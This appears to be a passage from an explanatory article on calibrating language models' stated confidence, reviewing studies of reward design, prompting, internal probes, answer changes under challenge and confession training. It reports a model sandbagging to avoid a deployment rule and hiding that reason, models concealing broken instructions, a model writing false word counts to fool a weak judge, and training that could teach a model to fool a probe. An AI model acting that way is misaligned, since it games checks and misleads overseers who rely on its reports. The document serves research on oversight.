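Tan, Lin and colleagues (2026) trained small models with these and other rewards in *On the effectiveness of reward functions in reinforcement learning for confidence calibration*. For one set of questions, the researchers removed some of the accompanying source texts to make the questions harder. The table shows how often Qwen2.5-3B answered these questions correctly after training.

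| Reward | Easy | Medium | Hard |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correctness only | 62.7% | 42.5% | 21.0% |
| Correctness minus Brier loss | 63.2% | 41.8% | 20.3% |
| Correctness minus twice the Brier loss | 53.0% | 23.2% | 9.6% |
| Correctness minus logarithmic loss | 20.2% | 6.2% | 2.0% |
| Minus Brier loss only | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% |

With twice the Brier loss in the reward, the model lost about a sixth of its right answers on easy questions and more than half on hard ones. This fits the theory, because this reward favours a wrong answer only when the chance of being right is below 50%. Some of the models trained on faulty rewards replied "Unknown" with a confidence of 0. That reply is honest in a sense, and an overseer might prefer it to a guess, but it loses answers that would have been right.

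The theory predicts when a wrong answer will get a higher reward, but a model still has to discover this during training. Doubling the Brier loss hardly affected accuracy on one set of mathematics problems but reduced it to almost zero on another.

The reward that Damani and colleagues used was much safer. Accuracy was lower than with a reward for correctness alone in nine of ten comparisons across four sets of questions, but never by more than about two percentage points. The ten comparisons come from only four pairs of training runs, so these small losses could be due to chance.

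### Training for calibrated reports

Damani and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-7B, a base model, on 20,000 questions that require combining facts from several paragraphs. They removed the relevant paragraphs from some questions so the model would often have good reason to be unsure. In each reply, the model reasoned, answered, analysed what could be wrong and stated its confidence. They tested it on questions of the same kind with all the paragraphs present, and on six unfamiliar question sets covering trivia, mathematics, science and common sense.

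| Training | Accuracy, familiar | Calibration error, familiar | Accuracy, unfamiliar | Calibration error, unfamiliar |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 39.7% | 0.53 | 53.3% | 0.40 |
| Correctness only | 63.0% | 0.37 | 53.9% | 0.46 |
| Correctness minus Brier loss | 62.1% | 0.03 | 56.2% | 0.21 |

Ordinary training made the model more accurate on familiar questions, but its confidence was no better than chance at spotting errors on either familiar or unfamiliar questions (AUROC 0.50). The combined reward gave almost the same accuracy and raised the AUROC to 0.69 on familiar questions and 0.68 on unfamiliar ones. An error of 0.21 on unfamiliar questions is still large.

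The written analysis accounts for only part of the improvement, and changing the reward helped much more than changing the prompt. When the researchers prompted the ordinarily trained model to analyse its uncertainty too, its calibration error on unfamiliar questions fell from 0.46 to 0.39. A model trained with the combined reward had an error of 0.26 even when they told it to skip the analysis.

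One variant did make answers worse. Before training a model on mathematics, the researchers showed it 500 worked examples containing uncertainty analyses written by a stronger model. The resulting model was better calibrated than the version without the examples, but its accuracy on unfamiliar questions fell from 47.8% before any training to 43.8%. The researchers suspect that learning from the examples made it forget other things.

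Wang and colleagues found a further obstacle in models that already reason well. Before this kind of training, the three models they examined gave a confidence below 50% in fewer than 5% of replies. Reinforcement learning can reward only what a model tries. For a confidence value that the model picks with probability π, the researchers prove that

strength of the push towards or away from the value ≤ π × (best expected reward − worst expected reward)

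If a model writes "30%" only once in a thousand replies, training can barely increase how often it does so, even when 30% would be the right figure. After Wang and colleagues trained Qwen3-8B with the combined reward, its accuracy was 39.1% lower on a harder set of mathematics problems than on an easier one, but its average confidence was only 9.7% lower.

Their remedy is to first teach the model to use the whole confidence scale. They sample 50 replies to each question and give each reply a target halfway between the question's success rate and that reply's own result (1 if right, 0 if wrong). If 30 of the 50 replies are right, the right replies get a target of 80% and the wrong ones 30%, so the average target is still 60%. They then train the model on equal numbers of replies for each target. The model learns confidence from all of these replies but learns reasoning only from the right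 ones.

| Training of Qwen3-8B | Accuracy, mathematics | Calibration error, mathematics | Accuracy, unfamiliar | Calibration error, unfamiliar |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 59.3% | 0.34 | 45.4% | 0.47 |
| Correctness only | 64.2% | 0.32 | 43.9% | 0.52 |
| Correctness minus Brier loss | 65.3% | 0.14 | 44.0% | 0.31 |
| The same, after practice with the whole scale | 67.2% | 0.09 | 45.7% | 0.18 |

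The practice stage also helped four other training methods, but none of them got calibration error below 0.17 on unfamiliar questions. On its own, the practice stage nearly halved calibration error on those questions but lowered the AUROC from 0.66 to 0.61.

*From Hidden States to Stated Confidence* (2026) describes a failed attempt that fits this account. The researchers trained Qwen3-14B on trivia questions with a similar reward for 437 steps. Accuracy moved between 69% and 81%, while average confidence stayed between 91% and 93%. The researchers had tuned the runs only lightly, so better settings might have worked.

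*Decoupling Reasoning and Confidence* (2026) argues that accuracy and calibration also interfere with each other during training, because a change that improves one can worsen the other. This doesn't contradict the proof by Damani and colleagues, which concerns the best possible policy. Individual steps towards that policy can still improve one at the expense of the other.

### Comparing ways to ask

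An overseer who can't retrain a model can still choose how to ask it about its uncertainty. Meyer and colleagues compared four measures on the same 99 trivia questions.

| Measure | DeepSeek Flash, calibration error | DeepSeek Flash, AUROC | Claude Sonnet 5, calibration error | Claude Sonnet 5, AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Confidence stated with the answer | 0.03 | 0.96 | 0.05 | 0.94 |
| Confidence stated in a separate step | 0.13 | 0.92 | 0.07 | 0.96 |
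| Agreement with three further answers | 0.06 | 0.77 | 0.14 | 0.79 |
| Average of the first and third | 0.03 | 0.97 | 0.07 | 0.93 |

Asking for confidence in a separate step made DeepSeek underconfident. Its average confidence was 78%, although 91% of its answers were right. Claude's confidence ratings from the separate step ranked its answers slightly better but were less well calibrated. Asking separately keeps the confidence question from affecting the answer, but these results give no reason to expect that it will always produce a better confidence estimate.

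Averaging stated confidence with agreement had no reliable benefit either. If a model states 60% for a wrong answer and repeats the mistake in all three further attempts, agreement is 100% and the average rises to 80%. Averaging helps when the two measures are wrong in different ways, but a misconception that persists across attempts affects both. The comparison included only eight or nine errors per model, so it could have missed a moderate gain or loss.

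Wording matters as much as design for an overseer who uses a confidence cut-off. When Meyer and colleagues reworded the separate question, confidence crossed the 80% line for between 4% and 9% of answers. An overseer who checked every answer below 80% would therefore have checked a different set, even though the answers themselves were the same.

The answer key needs checking as well. The automatic grading marked four of DeepSeek's correct answers and three of Claude's as wrong. Such mistakes make a model's justified confidence look like overconfidence in a test, and would penalize the model for that confidence in training.

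A third design is to flag answers whose stated confidence differs a lot from an internal measure. This makes sense only if the internal measure is good enough to correct the stated one. Damani and colleagues' results suggest it often isn't. They trained a linear probe to predict correctness from the activations of their ordinarily trained model, and its AUROC was 0.55 on familiar questions and 0.53 on unfamiliar ones. The average token probability of the answer did better, at 0.72 and 0.60. A second full model, trained only to predict whether the first was right, reached 0.66 and 0.58.

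On unfamiliar questions, none of these matched the 0.68 achieved by the stated confidence of the model with the combined reward, although that model was judging its own answers, not the same set. Flags on such questions might often reflect mistakes in the internal measure. Token probabilities that vary with the prompt would add more false alarms. Before relying on such flags, an overseer could compare answers with the same stated confidence to see whether the flagged ones are wrong more often.

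### Confidence after a challenge

Overseers often test an answer by disputing it. Jawaid, Hanif and colleagues (2026) did this in *Geometric Parrots* to ten models that can read images, using computer-generated scenes whose correct answers they knew exactly. Each model answered an open question about a scene and stated its confidence. In one condition, it then saw three replies, supposedly from other models, that unanimously contradicted it. The replies gave a plausible wrong answer if the model had been right and the correct answer if it had been wrong. In a control condition, the researchers asked for a final answer without showing it any replies.

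GPT-5.6 Luna abandoned 66% of its right answers after seeing the false replies, compared with 5% in the control. Its average confidence rose from 92% to 95%. Claude Opus 5 abandoned 16% of its right answers, compared with none in the control, and its average confidence fell from 75% to 74%. Across all ten models and three conditions, including one with real replies from other models, average confidence changed by no more than eight percentage points.

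An overseer who saw only the final number would therefore get little sign that a model had changed its answer. But the averages cover every answer, including wrong ones that the replies corrected, so rises and falls in confidence may partly cancel out. The number also refers to whichever answer the model gives last, so a model could sincerely report 90% confidence in one answer and then 90% in another.

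*How Overconfidence in Initial Choices and Underconfidence Under Criticism Modulate Change* (Kumaran, Fleming and colleagues, 2025) instead measured confidence from token probabilities, and tracked confidence in the original answer whatever the model chose later. The main model, Gemma 3 12B, picked one of two latitudes for a city and then saw advice from an invented adviser with a stated accuracy. If a model is 80% sure and an adviser who is right 70% of the time disagrees, the odds that the model's answer is right should fall from 4:1 to about 1.7:1, or 63%. The models gave opposing advice more weight than this kind of calculation justifies, and much more than they gave supporting advice.

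The models were also more likely to keep an answer they could see. Gemma changed its answer 13% of the time when its first answer was visible and 33% of the time when the researchers had hidden it. The same model can therefore both stick to its answers too much and doubt them too much.

The two studies are compatible because a model's confidence in its first answer can fall sharply while it reports high confidence in its new one. After a challenge, an overseer should ask for the model's confidence in both answers and keep the original number for comparison. If a model went from 92% confidence in one answer to 95% in another because three strangers repeated themselves, the overseer has reason to check the new answer despite the high number.

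### Rewarding an honest report separately

Developers can also separate the reward for honesty from the reward for the task. OpenAI's *How confessions can keep language models honest* (2025) describes a version of GPT-5 Thinking trained to write a second output, called a confession, after its answer. The confession lists what the instructions required, whether the answer complied, and any uncertainties or difficult judgment calls. A separate model scores the confession only for honesty, and nothing in it affects the reward for the answer. A model that cheated on a test therefore keeps any reward it got for cheating and receives more for admitting it.

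In tests designed to provoke bad behaviour, the model broke its instructions and failed to admit it in an average of 4.4% of all cases. If it had misbehaved in 20% of cases, for example, it would have concealed or missed about a fifth of its misbehaviour.

OpenAI found that almost all the missed cases involved real confusion, such as ambiguous instructions or a mistake the model hadn't noticed, which would make those reports inaccurate rather than dishonest. This conclusion depends on judging from the model's output whether it knew what it had done, which is harder if a model hides its intentions well.

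Barak, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Why We Are Excited About Confessions*, explain why honesty might earn a model more reward even when the judge is fallible. If a dishonest confession fools the judge half the time, honesty earns more on average as long as the judge accepts honest confessions more than half the time. An admission of cheating should be easy to accept because the model can point to exactly what it did, whereas a judge looking for hidden faults has to search the whole answer.

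The argument is weaker for subtle faults. If the judge notices only 1% of the time that an admission is missing, but misunderstands an honest account of complicated tampering 5% of the time, the system scores better by staying silent. The uncertainties that matter most to an overseer may be similarly subtle.

Further training made the model more likely to admit bad behaviour in most tests. The exception was a test of sandbagging, which means deliberately performing below one's ability. The model often admitted giving wrong answers in this test, but didn't mention that it gave them to avoid a rule against deploying models with high scores. Barak and colleagues treat most of these partial admissions as borderline cases, but the missing reason is the important part for an overseer.

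Confessions are mostly about whether the model followed instructions, so they don't show that a separate reward produces honest probabilities. Wang and colleagues provide a more direct test. One of the five methods they compared trains a model for correctness first, then stops training the reasoning and trains only the stated confidence. Accuracy was about the same as with the combined reward. Calibration error was slightly higher on mathematics (0.17 against 0.14) but lower on unfamiliar questions (0.24 against 0.31). Since training the confidence this way can't reward a worse answer, the developer doesn't have to balance the two rewards so carefully.

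Separation works only if later training preserves it. If a developer trains the same model on users' approval, and users prefer answers with high confidence numbers, the training will again reward the model for sounding sure.

### When a training signal stops being a check

*From Hidden States to Stated Confidence* trains a model's stated confidence to match an internal measure based on its activations. On familiar questions, this gave a calibration error of 0.03. But an overseer may then lose the internal measure as an independent check.

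Suppose a probe of a model's activations puts the model's confidence at 60%, while the model states 95%. If training rewards agreement between the two numbers, the model can learn to state 60%, as intended, or it can learn activations that make the probe read 95%. Either change earns the reward and leaves the overseer with two matching numbers.

No experiment described here directly tests whether training against a check on confidence spoils the check, but OpenAI saw this happen with a check on answers. OpenAI deliberately trained a model against a weak judge that was bad at counting words. The model learned to write false word counts after its sentences, and its score from the weak judge rose while its accuracy, as measured by a stronger judge, fell. Training against a check doesn't always spoil it, though, because the model's confessions became more honest during the same training even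 though the same weak judge scored them.

Developers can reduce the risk by freezing a copy of the model before training and using the probe's readings from that copy as fixed targets. Training then doesn't reward the model for changing its activations. The activations may still drift as the model learns, so developers would have to retest the probe on questions with known answers before trusting it.

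Known outcomes are safer training targets than internal signals, because a model can't change whether Canberra is the capital of Australia by changing its activations. An overseer can train the stated confidence on outcomes and keep at least one internal measure out of training. Barak and colleagues similarly value a model's written reasoning partly because the only pressure on it is to be useful for the task. In many of their tests, a monitor that read the reasoning was better at detecting what had influenced the model than one that read the confession.
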